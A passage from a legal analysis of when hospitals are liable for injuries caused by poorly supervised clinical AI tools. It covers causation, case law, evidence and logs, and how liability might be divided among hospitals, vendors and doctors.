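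## Proving that poor supervision caused an injury

An injured patient must prove both that the hospital was careless in supervising its AI tool and that this carelessness caused the injury. A hospital that broke its own AI policy, or never wrote one, may therefore still owe the patient nothing. Causation is often the hardest part to prove, because even a well-supervised tool misses some patients, so better supervision might not have prevented the injury.

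### Court decisions on software injuries

American courts have decided few cases about injuries from medical software, and even fewer involving AI. Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, reviewed 803 court cases and analyzed 51 decisions about physical injuries from AI or other software, in medicine and elsewhere.

The medical cases fell into three groups. In some, the software managed care or resources. In *Lowe v. Cerner*, for example, a confusing screen led doctors to think they had scheduled treatment when they had not, and the court upheld the claim against the developer. In others, doctors consulted software before making a decision. The rest involved software inside devices, such as an infusion pump that gave a fatal dose of morphine after someone reprogrammed it wrongly.

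*Ambrose v. St. Joseph's Hospital of Atlanta* is the closest of these cases to a claim for poor supervision. The plaintiffs alleged that the hospital caused harm by failing to update the software on a surgical microscope. Because the software handled administrative functions, they could sue for ordinary negligence instead of malpractice.

Patients struggled when they could show that software had made an error but not how and why. Judges also did not seem to distinguish AI from other software, so a ruling about a microscope could affect a later case about a sepsis model. The review is a better guide to legal arguments than to a patient's chances of winning, because claims that settle early rarely produce a written decision.

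### *Sampson v. HeartWise*

The Supreme Court of Alabama decided *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* in 2023. Joshua Sampson, aged twenty-nine, went to the Isaac Health clinic in August 2015 because his father had died of a congenital heart defect. The clinic used HeartWise's screening program. Clinic staff performed up to 31 tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise's office in Texas, where employees entered the measurements into software that labeled each result normal or abnormal.

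Sampson's report described his heart ultrasound as normal. One of the clinic's doctors later testified that nobody had interpreted the actual ultrasound images before Sampson died. According to his mother, a nurse practitioner told him in substance that he had a clean bill of health. He collapsed and died seventeen days later, and a private autopsy found an inherited disease of the heart muscle.

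His widow sued for wrongful death. The trial judge ruled against her on everything, and the Supreme Court reversed part of that decision:

| Claim | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud by HeartWise | Revived | A jury could find that the company's website had helped persuade Sampson to go |
| Fraud by the clinic | Failed | He saw its brochure and sign only after arriving for his appointment |
| Negligence by HeartWise | Failed | Diagnosis was the doctors' job, and there was no evidence that HeartWise had done its own job badly |
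| Negligence by the clinic and doctors | Revived | They had never asked the judge to dismiss it |

The court rejected the negligence claim against HeartWise for several reasons. The license left the clinic to make final decisions about patients, so HeartWise was responsible only for entering data correctly and for the accuracy of the software's rules. The widow had not alleged a mistake in either, and none of her experts testified that the report should have flagged a problem. Her claim was also really about medical care, which Alabama's malpractice statute governs, and both sides agreed that the statute did not cover HeartWise.

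Summaries of the case can mislead. The court found no evidence that the software had misclassified anything, and it revived the claim against the doctors only on procedural grounds. But Mello and Guha write that the software wrongly classified Sampson as normal, and that the case could go to trial because the doctors should have questioned the result. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, attributes the developer's success to its license alone and does not mention that the fraud claim survived.

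*Sampson* offers little guidance on hospitals because the defendant was a clinic and nobody claimed that it had supervised the software badly. The most useful testimony came from the widow's cardiologist, who blamed the clinic for putting a 29-year-old man through a program designed for people in their fifties. By analogy, a patient could argue that a hospital let its staff use a sound tool on patients it wasn't designed for. The patient would then have to prove that the right test would have found the disease in time to treat it.

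### Recent lawsuits

No American appellate court appears to have decided whether a hospital is liable for failing to supervise a clinical AI tool. Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* found little case law on duty, causation or the division of liability when patients blame AI tools for injuries.

The suits that have attracted attention in 2026 raise other issues. According to MPR News' *Lawsuit alleges Mayo Clinic cuts corners with AI* (2026), Traci Tamiko Eto, who led AI compliance at Mayo, claims it fired her for reporting that colleagues had bypassed required reviews. Her complaint also describes ten whistleblower reports about a digital assistant, including allegations that staff tried to disguise a 67 percent error rate. Mayo said it is committed to developing AI responsibly and does not comment on litigation. Eto is suing over her job rather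 than an injury, though an injured patient could use her allegations, if true, as evidence of what Mayo knew.

Dayton Children's Hospital faces a class action over note-drafting software, but the dispute is about recordings rather than wrong notes (Van Alstin, *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*). Other suits allege injuries but are against developers. A Florida man says ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed him, CBS News reported, and the patients in the TruDi cases have sued over a surgical navigation system.

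Lawsuits over AI errors may be more common than public records show. *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts* (Brady, 2026) reports no public malpractice cases tied to note-drafting software, but Bill Satterwhite, a doctor and lawyer, told Brady "that doesn't mean there are zero". Parties often settle on confidential terms, as the doctor in *Walling* did, and a patient may never learn that software wrote the note.

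### Detection, response and outcome

To connect a hospital's poor supervision with an injury, a patient has to prove three things:

1. **Detection:** better supervision would have revealed the fault before staff used the tool on this patient.
2. **Response:** the hospital would then have repaired, restricted or switched off the tool in time.
3. **Outcome:** the patient would have fared better as a result.

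Whether testing would have detected a problem in time to help a patient depends largely on when the patient was scanned. In the CT triage example, the hospital with 4,000 scans a month needed about sixteen days of testing to detect the fall in sensitivity from 85 to 70 percent after an update. A patient scanned on the tenth day cannot argue that the test would have prevented the injury, because it would not yet have been finished. A patient scanned two months after the update has a good argument, though the test is not certain to detect the fall. At the hospital with 200 scans a month, where the test takes nearly eleven months, most patients would have to rely on a quicker precaution, such as investigating each known miss.

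A hospital might argue that it would have kept using the tool whatever the test had shown. Britain's House of Lords considered a similar argument in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997). A doctor failed to come to a two-year-old boy who was struggling to breathe, and later said she would not have put a tube into his airway even if she had come. The judges held that the boy could still win if withholding the tube would itself have been negligent. He lost because expert evidence supported withholding it. American courts need not follow *Bolitho*, but its reasoning is persuasive. A hospital should not escape liability for failing to test a tool by saying it would have carelessly ignored the results.

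Proving that better supervision would have changed the outcome is difficult because doctors make their own decisions. The Supreme Court of Texas faced this problem in a 2025 case that did not involve AI. Ireille Williams-Bush, aged thirty-five, arrived at a hospital with chest pain, shortness of breath and severe fainting. Her doctors treated her for a heart attack and sent her home without checking for a blood clot in her lungs. She died three days later, and an autopsy found clots in her heart and lungs. Her husband's expert said that the hospital should have had a protocol requiring tests for such clots in patients like her.

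In *Bush v. Columbia Medical Center of Arlington Subsidiary, L.P.*, Justice Huddle wrote for seven of the nine justices that the expert had adequately explained "how and why" the missing protocol led to the patient's death. The ruling allowed her husband's claim to continue past an early screening stage with a lenient standard, but did not decide whether he had proved causation. Justice Bland dissented, arguing that a hospital does not control independent doctors, so a court cannot presume that a policy would have changed their decisions.

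Bland's objection is weaker when the hospital's failure concerns software, because a hospital can restore an earlier version of a program without any doctor's agreement. But it still applies after the tool raises a flag, since a doctor has to act on the flag.

### When a fall in sensitivity is enough

In a civil trial, a patient must usually prove that the hospital's negligence more likely than not caused the injury, which means a probability above 50 percent. Of every 100 patients with the condition, the CT tool missed 15 before the update and 30 after it. If the new version misses everyone the old one missed and 15 others, the share of its misses due to the fall is

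(30 − 15) ÷ 30 = 50%

A patient with no other evidence loses, because the chances are exactly even and the patient has the burden of proof. If sensitivity had fallen to 65 percent, the tool would miss 35 patients, and the share of misses due to the decline would be (35 − 15) ÷ 35, or about 57 percent, which would be enough on this point.

The share exceeds 50 percent only when the miss rate more than doubles. Under *Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals v. Havner* (1997), a case about a morning sickness drug, Texas courts look for a similar doubling of risk when a plaintiff relies on population studies. Bland cited *Havner* in *Bush*, noting that such a plaintiff must also resemble the people in the studies and rule out other plausible causes.

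Oddly, this threshold makes a hospital with a poor tool safer from claims about a decline in performance than a hospital with a good one. If a tool's sensitivity falls from 95 to 85 percent, its miss rate triples from 5 to 15 percent, and two-thirds of its misses are due to the fall. If sensitivity falls from 60 to 40 percent, twice as many patients lose a flag they would have received, but only a third of the misses are due to the fall. Patients harmed by the poor tool could still argue that the hospital should never have approved it.

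The 50 percent figure is also a minimum, because an update may correct some old errors while introducing new ones. Suppose the new version finds 5 of the 15 patients the old one missed. Its 30 misses must then include 20 patients whom the old version would have flagged, and the share rises to 67 percent. Finding the actual share requires running both versions on the same scans, because the sensitivity figures alone are not enough to calculate it.

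A patient whom the tool flags may still be injured. Suppose doctors act on 80 percent of true alerts, as in the earlier override example, and that acting promptly would have prevented the injury in 70 percent of those cases. Even if sensitivity fell to 65 percent, the probability that the drop in sensitivity caused a particular injury would be 0.57 × 0.80 × 0.70, or about 32 percent. This calculation assumes that the hospital would have found and corrected the fault in time.

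### Substantial factor and lost chance

Under *Thompson*, a Pennsylvania patient must prove that the hospital's negligence was a substantial factor in the injury, but the meaning of "substantial factor" varies by state. In Texas, as Huddle explained, the patient must also prove that the harm would not have occurred without the negligence, so showing a probability of exactly 50 percent is not enough.

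Pennsylvania requires less proof of causation than Texas. *Hamil v. Bashline* (1978) concerned a hospital that failed to treat a man with severe chest pain. The state's highest court held that once an expert testifies that negligence increased the risk of harm, a jury may decide whether that increased risk was a substantial factor in causing the harm. By analogy, an expert's testimony that poor monitoring had doubled the risk of a missed bleed might get a patient's case to a jury in Pennsylvania but not in Texas.

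Some states also allow a claim for a lost chance, which treats a reduced chance of a better outcome as an injury in itself. In *Herskovits v. Group Health* (1983), a late diagnosis of lung cancer reduced a man's chance of surviving five years from 39 to 25 percent. He would probably have died within five years even with a timely diagnosis, but the Supreme Court of Washington let the claim proceed. The Supreme Court of Texas rejected the doctrine in *Kramer v. Lewisville Memorial Hospital* (1993).

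A common way to calculate damages for a lost chance is to multiply the full award by the fall in the chance, which would be 14 percent in *Herskovits*. Applying this method to software is an argument by analogy. The table is based on four assumptions: 100 patients have the condition, a flag would have prevented all harm, each missed patient suffers harm worth $1 million, and the new version misses everyone the old one missed.

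| Sensitivity after the update | Harm due to the fall | Paid under the ordinary rule | Paid for the fall in chance | Paid for the share of misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | $15 million | $0 | $4.5 million | $15 million |
| 65% | $20 million | $35 million | $7 million | $20 million |

Under the ordinary rule, the hospital pays nothing in the first case and far too much in the second, where it compensates 15 patients whom the old version would also have missed. Multiplying each missed patient's damages by the drop in the chance of being flagged makes the total too low in both cases, because patients whom the tool flagged lost the same chance but suffered no harm and will not sue. The hospital would pay the correct total if it compensated each missed patient according to the share of misses caused by the drop. That method would be a reform, however, and a patient would still have to prove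 that better supervision would have ended the drop in time.

### Running the scan again

Software offers evidence that is not available when a radiologist misses something. Nobody can restore a radiologist to the same state of knowledge and attention and ask for a second reading, but an expert can run a stored scan through an earlier version of a program. The expert would proceed as follows:

1. Obtain the original scan, along with the settings the hospital used that day.
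2. Run it through the version the hospital was using, and check that the program gives the same output as before.
3. Run it through the earlier version with the same settings.

If the earlier version flags the bleed, the expert has shown that the update caused the tool to miss it, so the patient no longer needs the 50 or 57 percent figure. The probability of causation in the earlier calculation then rises from 32 percent to 0.80 × 0.70, or 56 percent, which is enough for the patient to win. If both versions miss the bleed, the hospital has a strong defense to a claim about the update.

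The comparison has to match the patient's claim. If the claim is that a sepsis program's alert threshold was too high, the expert does not need an old version of the program. In the earlier example, the patient scored 70 when the threshold was 80, so the recorded score already proves that a threshold of 65 would have produced an alert. The expert must also use only the data that the program had at the time, because a laboratory result that arrived an hour later could change the score and make the program look better than it was.

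A language model may give a different answer each time, so a single run proves little. Suppose an expert runs each version 100 times on a recording of the visit, and the old version omits the patient's drug allergy 10 times and the new one 80 times. By the same formula as before, the update caused at least (80 − 10) ÷ 80, or about 88 percent, of the new version's omissions. This is strong evidence, but the expert can obtain it only if the hospital kept the recording and the developer still has both versions.

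An earlier version also doesn't help when the patients or equipment have changed but the program has not. At Mayo, an artery tool failed because new scanners produced thinly sliced images. An expert might be able to combine the thin slices into thicker ones and run the tool again, but the other side could fairly object that the altered images differ from what a scanner would have produced.

### Logs and missing records

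A patient's expert can reconstruct what happened only if the hospital or vendor has kept certain records:

- the scan, recording or patient data that the program received
- its output, with the time
- the software version, alert threshold and other settings
- who received the alert, when they opened it and what they did next.

These records are relevant to every part of the causal chain. Version records show when a fault began, which helps establish whether the hospital had time to detect it. Alert logs can show whether doctors usually acted on a flag quickly enough to affect the patient's outcome.

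A hospital normally has to preserve relevant evidence once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. The consequences of losing it vary by state. In *Public Health Trust of Dade County v. Valcin* (1987), a hospital could not produce the surgeon's report on a sterilization operation. The Florida Supreme Court held that when missing records of this kind prevent a patient from proving a case, the hospital must prove that it was not negligent. By analogy, a Florida hospital that could not say which version of a program read a scan might have to prove that its supervision was adequate.

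Federal courts are more lenient about electronic records. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge may tell jurors to presume that lost data was unfavorable only if the party that lost it intended to deprive the other side of it. If the hospital was careless, the judge may order only what is needed to repair the damage to the patient's case. Automatic deletion of a program's logs after 30 days would therefore rarely lead to a presumption if it happened before anyone expected a suit. A hospital that let the deletions continue after a serious injury would run a much greater risk of sanctions.

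Keeping everything would be expensive and would put privacy at risk. The Dayton Children's suit, for example, concerns recordings that the hospital allegedly let a vendor take offsite. But hospitals already archive scans, and adding a version number and an alert threshold to each result costs almost nothing. A reasonable hospital would keep those for as long as the medical record and keep recordings for a shorter time. After a suspected injury, it would save everything and ask the vendor to preserve the version in use. These records could also clear the hospital by showing that the earlier version would have missed the same bleed.

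### Res ipsa loquitur and opaque models

A patient who has no records may try to rely on *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), which allows a jury to infer negligence from the accident itself. The doctrine comes from *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), an English case in which a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse onto a man in the street. The plaintiff usually has to show that such accidents do not ordinarily happen without negligence and that the defendant controlled whatever caused the harm.

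A missed brain bleed does not meet that test, because the CT tool missed 15 percent of cases even when it was working properly. A triage program that receives no scans for six hours while nobody notices is a better candidate, since ordinary care would normally reveal such a failure. Control is also hard to show, because the hospital may choose the settings while the vendor controls the model and its updates. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), the Supreme Court of California required everyone who had been in charge of an unconscious patient to explain his shoulder injury. A patient could ask a court to treat the hospital and the vendor the same way, but judges elsewhere have been cautious about extending *Ybarra*.

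Most patients will therefore need expert evidence, which opaque models make harder to obtain. Hogan Lovells notes that a wrong output may result from the tool, the way a clinician used it, or both. An expert who cannot see how a model reached its output may struggle to tell which. Mello and Guha write that most states also require a patient suing the developer to show that a reasonable, safer design was available.

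A claim for poor supervision is easier in this respect. The patient does not have to explain why the model began missing more bleeds. They must prove only that it did, that a reasonable check would have revealed it, and that correcting the problem would have prevented the injury. A hospital can count missed bleeds without knowing how the model works. According to Bettelheim, hospitals generally want developers to monitor the tools because the "black box" nature of many systems can make flaws hard to identify, but that is a poor excuse for not counting missed bleeds.

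Opacity still makes causation hard to prove when the fault affects only some patients. Suppose a hospital should have known that its sepsis model performed badly for dialysis patients, and the model missed an infection in one of them. The model might have missed it for another reason, such as a normal temperature. An expert could change only the kidney results in the stored record and run the model again. If the score then rose above the alert threshold, that would support the patient's case. But the altered record could contain a combination of results that no real patient would have, so a jury should give this test less weight than a rerun of the original data.

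## Dividing responsibility among hospital, vendor and clinician

A hospital can count the brain bleeds that an AI tool misses, but usually only the vendor can fix the model. Courts created the hospital's duty to supervise with doctors in mind, whom a hospital can question, restrict or dismiss, so it is fair to ask whether the duty should also cover software whose inner workings the hospital cannot inspect.

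Suppose the small hospital with 200 head CTs a month has no radiologist at night. Evening scans wait until morning unless the triage tool flags them. The vendor installs an update without its usual tests, and the update lowers the tool's sensitivity from 85 to 70 percent at all 500 of the vendor's customers, which are about the same size. Three weeks later, the tool fails to flag a woman's bleed. A radiologist finds it eight hours later, too late to prevent a permanent disability, and her losses come to $2 million. The old version would have flagged the scan, and prompt treatment would have prevented the disability.

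### The case for placing the duty on hospitals

The hospital chose the tool and also chose to let scans wait overnight. The second decision turned a missed flag into an eight-hour delay, and the vendor may not know about it. The hospital could have paid a remote radiologist to read urgent scans at night, or told its emergency doctors to call one whenever a patient had stroke symptoms. Either precaution could have protected this patient, whatever caused the tool to miss her bleed.

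Hospitals also see what happens to patients. Anyone who compared the radiologist's morning report with the tool's output could see the miss, but the vendor would learn of it only if the hospital sent the report.

A hospital can insure against the loss much more easily than a patient can. If 500 hospitals shared the risk equally and one of them had a $2 million loss each year, each would pay $4,000 a year, plus a share of the insurer's expenses. The patient also relied on the hospital, as patients did in *Bing* and *Jackson*, and has probably never heard of the vendor.

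Glenn Cohen, a health law professor at Harvard, told Law360 that some liability should fall on developers and some on hospital systems that buy AI and implement it poorly. His view supports a duty on hospitals to choose and use tools carefully, which is narrower than liability for every fault in them.

### The case against

In the three weeks after the update, the small hospital would have seen about three bleeds, far too few to reveal the fall in sensitivity. The vendor's 500 customers together would scan enough patients for the same test in about sixteen hours, if they sent the vendor their radiologists' reports. The vendor could then restore the old version everywhere at once. Without the vendor's help, each hospital would have to find the fault itself, and many have no statistician.

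The New Mexico Court of Appeals had similar doubts about medical devices in *Parker v. St. Vincent Hospital* (1996), a case about jaw implants. It refused to hold the hospital strictly liable for a badly designed implant that the treating doctor had selected, but left open whether the hospital had a duty to investigate the implant's safety. The court thought a hospital that did its own research might add little to the FDA's work, at considerable expense, and could draw the wrong conclusions from its small number of patients. But it saw little reason to excuse a hospital that federal law already required to investigate.

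Heavy liability could also discourage hospitals from using tools that help patients. If a hospital now pays for a third of the injuries from missed bleeds, and would pay for two-thirds after adopting a tool, it pays less in damages only if the tool prevents more than half of those injuries. A tool that prevented 40 percent would help patients but cost the hospital more in damages.

These are strong reasons not to expect a small hospital to detect a modest statistical decline by itself, but they do little to excuse it for leaving emergency scans unread overnight, a decision that required no knowledge of the model. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should often place a loss on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. By that principle, the vendor should pay for skipping its tests and the hospital for the overnight wait. But both failures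 caused this patient's injury, so the principle cannot be used to divide her $2 million between them.

### The American Medical Association's proposals

In October 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA) published an issue brief that would divide responsibility among doctors, developers and the organizations that deploy AI tools. Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* that the AMA believes doctors should not have to stand between AI and patient harm when they do not control much of the development and deployment. The AMA would hold accountable the party best positioned to understand a tool's risks and prevent or reduce the harm, according to Tanner (2026) in *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*. The AMA says the framework would protect patients and support responsible innovation.

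The AMA adopted a more specific policy in November. Bettelheim describes three main demands:

- Federal and state laws should protect doctors from liability when an AI product injures a patient although the doctor used it as intended.
- AI companies should have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data.
- Hospitals, health systems, insurers and technology vendors should be responsible for harmful errors when they require the use of a particular product.

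The AMA gives the example of a system that recommends a plausible treatment based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis. The doctor may have no way to check what data the system used, which is a good reason not to blame the doctor, but existing negligence law already protects doctors who act reasonably. Special protection from liability would matter most for doctors who used a tool as intended and were still careless, for example by overlooking obvious symptoms.

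The shield might not protect the emergency doctor in the example above. A triage tool is meant to move urgent scans forward, not to rule out a bleed. If the woman had a sudden severe headache and a weak arm, and the doctor let her scan wait because the tool hadn't flagged it, the doctor was not using the tool as intended.

Shielding doctors from liability could also harm patients if the legislature did not give them someone else to sue. A hospital's vicarious liability normally depends on somebody's negligence, so a statute declaring that the doctor was not negligent could defeat that claim. The risk is greater in Ohio, where a negligent-credentialing claim requires a finding that the doctor committed malpractice. If courts there applied the same requirement to AI tools, protecting the doctor could also end the claim against the hospital.

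The AMA's proposal about required tools is easier to defend. It resembles the rule in *Edwards* that a hospital can be liable for a bad policy when the nurse who followed it was not at fault. But the proposal might not require proof that the hospital should have known the tool was bad. Hospitals could also avoid the rule by calling a tool optional while making it hard to refuse, so a statute would need to cover strong pressure to use a tool as well as written orders.

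The AMA represents doctors and consistently takes positions that would limit their legal exposure. In its 2025 position on a federal AI action plan, the AMA asked for limits on doctors' liability for AI errors. The AMA's *For health AI to work, physicians and patients have to trust it* criticized the federal antidiscrimination rule for placing new duties on doctors who use algorithms. The AMA has also opposed principles from the Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license doctors. Jesse Ehrenfeld, a former AMA president, told Law360 that those principles would make the doctor solely liable for harm from an AI tool, whereas the AMA wants shared liability. His objection is sound if he describes the principles accurately, because a doctor cannot prevent a vendor from releasing an untested update.

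### Hospitals, device makers and the gap in monitoring

Hospitals would rather leave monitoring to developers and vendors, but device makers are wary of new duties. Bettelheim reports that the device makers' trade group, AdvaMed, is urging the FDA to keep its current approaches to evaluating generative AI devices and to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk.

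AdvaMed's position does not rule out monitoring high-risk tools, and applying the same program to a brain-bleed detector and a bone-measuring tool would be wasteful. But if hospitals leave monitoring to vendors and vendors do only what the FDA requires, some tools may go unmonitored. The FDA is considering whether AI-enabled devices need a new framework, but its authority does not cover all the software that hospitals use.

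A contract could fill the gap in the example. The hospital would send the tool's results and the matching radiology reports to the vendor each week. The vendor would test them together with its other customers' data and would have to report any significant decline in the tool's performance within a day. The hospital would still count runs, review known misses and decide what to do at night. This would be much cheaper than 500 separate monitoring programs. However, a hospital that never checked whether the vendor's reports were arriving would have a poor defense.

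### Control of AI agents

An AI agent can carry out a series of tasks with less supervision than a triage tool needs. It might read a patient's chart, order a test and schedule a follow-up visit. Brian Anderson, chief executive of the Coalition for Health AI, has said that many health systems and developers of the most advanced AI models are in a "standoff" over who will control these agents and take responsibility for them.

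Anderson said that in most states, health care providers are currently the liable party when something goes wrong with an AI tool. This is a fair warning to hospitals but too broad as a statement of law, since a patient usually has to prove negligence and may have a claim against the developer. Tanner also reports that hospitals fear an agent could act outside their protected systems and expose patients' private information.

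Control should matter a good deal in dividing responsibility. If a lab can change an agent's instructions or permissions without the hospital's consent, it is harder for the hospital to argue that it supervises the agent and for the lab to argue that it is only a supplier. The hospital still decides whether to connect the agent to its records and whether to let the agent order drugs. A sensible contract would let the hospital stop the agent immediately and require the hospital's approval before the lab gives the agent new powers.

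Some vendors have begun to accept responsibility. Doctronic, which is testing AI-assisted prescription renewals in Utah, has obtained malpractice insurance, and Anderson said the state was considering shared liability. Digital Diagnostics carries similar insurance for software that detects diabetic eye disease without a specialist. These vendors can estimate how often their systems will fail because the systems perform narrow tasks. A lab that sells a general-purpose agent cannot estimate its failure rate as easily, because each hospital may use the agent for different work.

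### Product liability

Under strict product liability, a patient must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but does not have to prove that the vendor was careless. American courts recognize three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is one item's departure from its intended design, a design defect affects every item, and a warning defect consists of inadequate instructions or warnings.

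The bad update fits best as a design defect, because every customer received the same faulty version. In many states, the woman would have to show that a reasonable, safer design was available. The previous version, which the vendor had been selling until three weeks earlier, is unusually good evidence of that. The vendor might answer that the new version was better at finding other conditions, and a court would then have to compare the two versions as a whole.

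She might never reach that point, because most courts have hesitated to treat health care software as a product. They reason that it only advises a doctor, who makes the final decision. That reasoning does not fit her case well, because the software decided which scans a radiologist would see that night. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, who studies algorithms in society, told Bettelheim that courts are concluding that companies that design, train and deploy AI systems bear responsibility for them. If courts extend that trend to medicine, the woman could benefit, but hospitals also deploy AI systems, so they could become defendants too.

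### Federal preemption

Under federal preemption, federal law displaces conflicting state law. For medical devices, Congress has barred states from imposing safety requirements that differ from or add to the FDA's. A state jury's verdict can count as such a requirement, so whether a patient may sue a device's manufacturer can depend on which route the FDA used to admit the device to the market.

In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court held that federal law preempted claims under New York law challenging the safety of a balloon catheter that had ruptured in Charles Riegel's coronary artery. The FDA had approved the catheter through premarket approval, the most demanding route, which requires evidence that a device is reasonably safe and effective. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court had allowed claims over a failed pacemaker to proceed. The FDA had only cleared the pacemaker,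 which required equivalence to an earlier device, not proof of safety.

Nearly all AI devices have reached the market through clearance, so preemption rarely protects their manufacturers. The Supreme Court has not decided how preemption applies to the De Novo route, which the FDA uses for new devices of low or moderate risk. This preemption provision does not cover software that is not a medical device.

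If the triage tool had premarket approval, the woman would probably need to show that the vendor had broken a federal requirement, for example by releasing a change that its FDA-authorized plan did not cover. Her claim about the hospital's overnight arrangements would be more likely to survive preemption, because it would not require the vendor to change the device. Preemption could therefore leave the hospital as the only defendant. It could also prevent the hospital from making the vendor share the cost, since the vendor would normally have to be liable to the patient too.

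### Contribution, indemnity and disclaimers

A defendant that has paid more than its share of a judgment can often recover the excess from others responsible for the same injury, which is called contribution. Suppose a jury awards a woman $2 million and assigns 70 percent of the fault to the vendor and 30 percent to the hospital. Under joint and several liability, she can collect the full amount from the hospital, which can then claim $1.4 million from the vendor. Under several liability, the hospital owes her $600,000 and she has to collect the rest from the vendor.

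The difference matters if the vendor is bankrupt. The hospital must then cover the unpaid $1.4 million under joint liability, while the patient loses it under several liability. Texas generally makes a defendant pay the other defendants' shares only if its own share of responsibility exceeds 50 percent, while Pennsylvania's usual threshold is 60 percent.

An indemnity clause is a promise to cover another party's losses. The vendor might promise to reimburse the hospital for injuries its software causes, but limit the amount to a year's license fee. If the fee is $60,000, a hospital that has paid the woman $2 million recovers only 3 percent of that amount. A clause can also require the hospital to reimburse the vendor. If the woman then sued only the vendor and won, the hospital might have to pay for the harm the untested update caused. Courts often read clauses that cover a party's own negligence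 narrowly, so whether a clause applies can depend on its exact wording.

Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, reports that the AMA's framework targets vendors' indemnification clauses. Restricting clauses that make customers pay for a vendor's own mistakes would help small hospitals most, because they have little bargaining power. It would probably raise license fees, but it would give vendors a reason to test their updates.

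Many licenses also contain a disclaimer that leaves final decisions to the clinician. The license in *Sampson* helped the developer because it limited the work the developer had agreed to do. Such a disclaimer is less convincing when the vendor sells a tool for use before any clinician looks at the scan. It may also hurt the hospital. If it states that the tool cannot rule out a bleed, it is evidence that the hospital knew this when it let unflagged scans wait.

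None of these clauses removes the patient's claim against the hospital, because she did not sign the license. If a Washington court applied *Essex* to software and treated the vendor as the hospital's delegate, the hospital would owe her the full $2 million for the vendor's negligence, even if its contract said the vendor alone was responsible. The contract would determine only how much the hospital could then recover from the vendor.

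Asking patients to sign a release would not protect the hospital from liability. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), the Supreme Court of California refused to enforce a form in which a patient released a hospital from liability for future negligence as a condition of admission. Patients who need treatment have little real power to bargain, especially in an emergency.

### Alternatives to the present rules

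Legislatures could make the hospital answer for all negligence in its care, make it share liability with the developer, or set up a fund that pays without asking who was at fault. The European Union has instead chosen strict liability for manufacturers. The table applies a version of each to the woman's case:

| System | What she must prove | Who pays her |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital enterprise liability | Negligence in the hospital's care that caused the injury | Hospital |
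| Common-enterprise liability | The tool's failure caused the injury | Hospital or vendor |
| No-fault fund | The missed flag caused the injury | Fund |
| EU Product Liability Directive | A defect in the tool that caused the injury | Vendor |

### Hospital enterprise liability

Kenneth Abraham and Paul Weiler argued for hospital enterprise liability in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1994. Under their proposal, a hospital would be liable for malpractice by its doctors, whether or not it employed them, and patients would no longer sue the doctors. This arrangement would give doctors most of what the AMA wants while still leaving patients a defendant who could pay.

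It would not automatically help the woman, because the vendor may have been careless rather than anyone on the medical staff. A statute would have to treat a vendor's negligence as the hospital's. She would then need to prove only that someone in the chain was careless. But a small hospital that had done everything reasonable would owe $2 million, and if its contract limited recovery from the vendor to $60,000, the vendor would have little financial reason to test the next update.

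French law goes further for public hospitals, which are liable without fault for injuries from defective equipment. In *Dutrueux* (2011), a heated mattress with a faulty temperature control burned a thirteen-year-old boy during surgery. The EU's Court of Justice held that European product liability law allowed the French rule, as long as patients could also sue the manufacturer. If French courts treated the triage tool as equipment, a patient injured by it would have to prove that the tool was defective, but not that the hospital supervised it carelessly.

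### Common-enterprise liability

Under common-enterprise liability, companies that provide a risky service together are jointly liable for the harm it causes. David Vladeck, a law professor at Georgetown University, proposed a version for driverless cars in 2014, drawing on consumer-protection cases in which courts had treated closely related companies as one. An injured person would not have to identify which company caused the failure.

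The woman could collect from either the hospital or the vendor without proving whether the model, the settings or the overnight wait was to blame, which helps her when the hospital and vendor hold all the evidence. But a hospital and its vendor are less closely related than the companies in Vladeck's examples, and they may have bargained against each other over the same risk.

The hospital and the vendor would still have to divide the loss. An equal split would charge the small hospital $1 million, which is too much if it had a doctor available at night, and would put too little pressure on a vendor that had skipped its tests. Dividing the loss according to what each party controlled would be fairer. The vendor would pay for the effects of its update and the hospital for those of its night staffing, but they would need the same expert evidence that the patient did not have to provide, though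 they can better afford it.

### No-fault funds

Virginia and Florida have no-fault programs for certain severe birth injuries. A federal program compensates people injured by vaccines with money from a tax on each dose. An AI fund could similarly charge a fee for each scan and pay patients without a malpractice trial.

In the earlier examples, the tool normally misses 30 bleeds in every 10,000 scans. At an average harm of $50,000, compensating those patients would cost about $150 a scan. The fund would cost much less if it paid only for misses caused by faulty updates. A fall to 70 percent sensitivity causes 30 extra misses in 10,000 scans, so a 10 percent chance of a fault that lasted all year would cost about $15 a scan. The small hospital would pay about $360,000 a year in the first case and $36,000 in the second, before administrative costs.

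The cheaper fund would require each patient to prove that the update caused the miss, so patients would still face one of the hardest parts of a lawsuit. The more expensive fund would pay for every miss by software, but patients whose bleeds a radiologist overlooked would still have to prove negligence. Either fund would pay the woman sooner than a lawsuit would, but funds usually limit awards, so she might receive much less than $2 million.

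A flat fee would also charge a careful vendor as much as a careless one, and a hospital with a night radiologist as much as one without. The fund could raise the fee for tools and hospitals with bad records, but a hospital that sees four bleeds a month would take years to build a meaningful record.

### The EU Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. A manufacturer is strictly liable for a defective product, one that does not provide the safety people are entitled to expect. The manufacturer can also be liable for a defect that arises later while the product remains under its control, including through its own updates.

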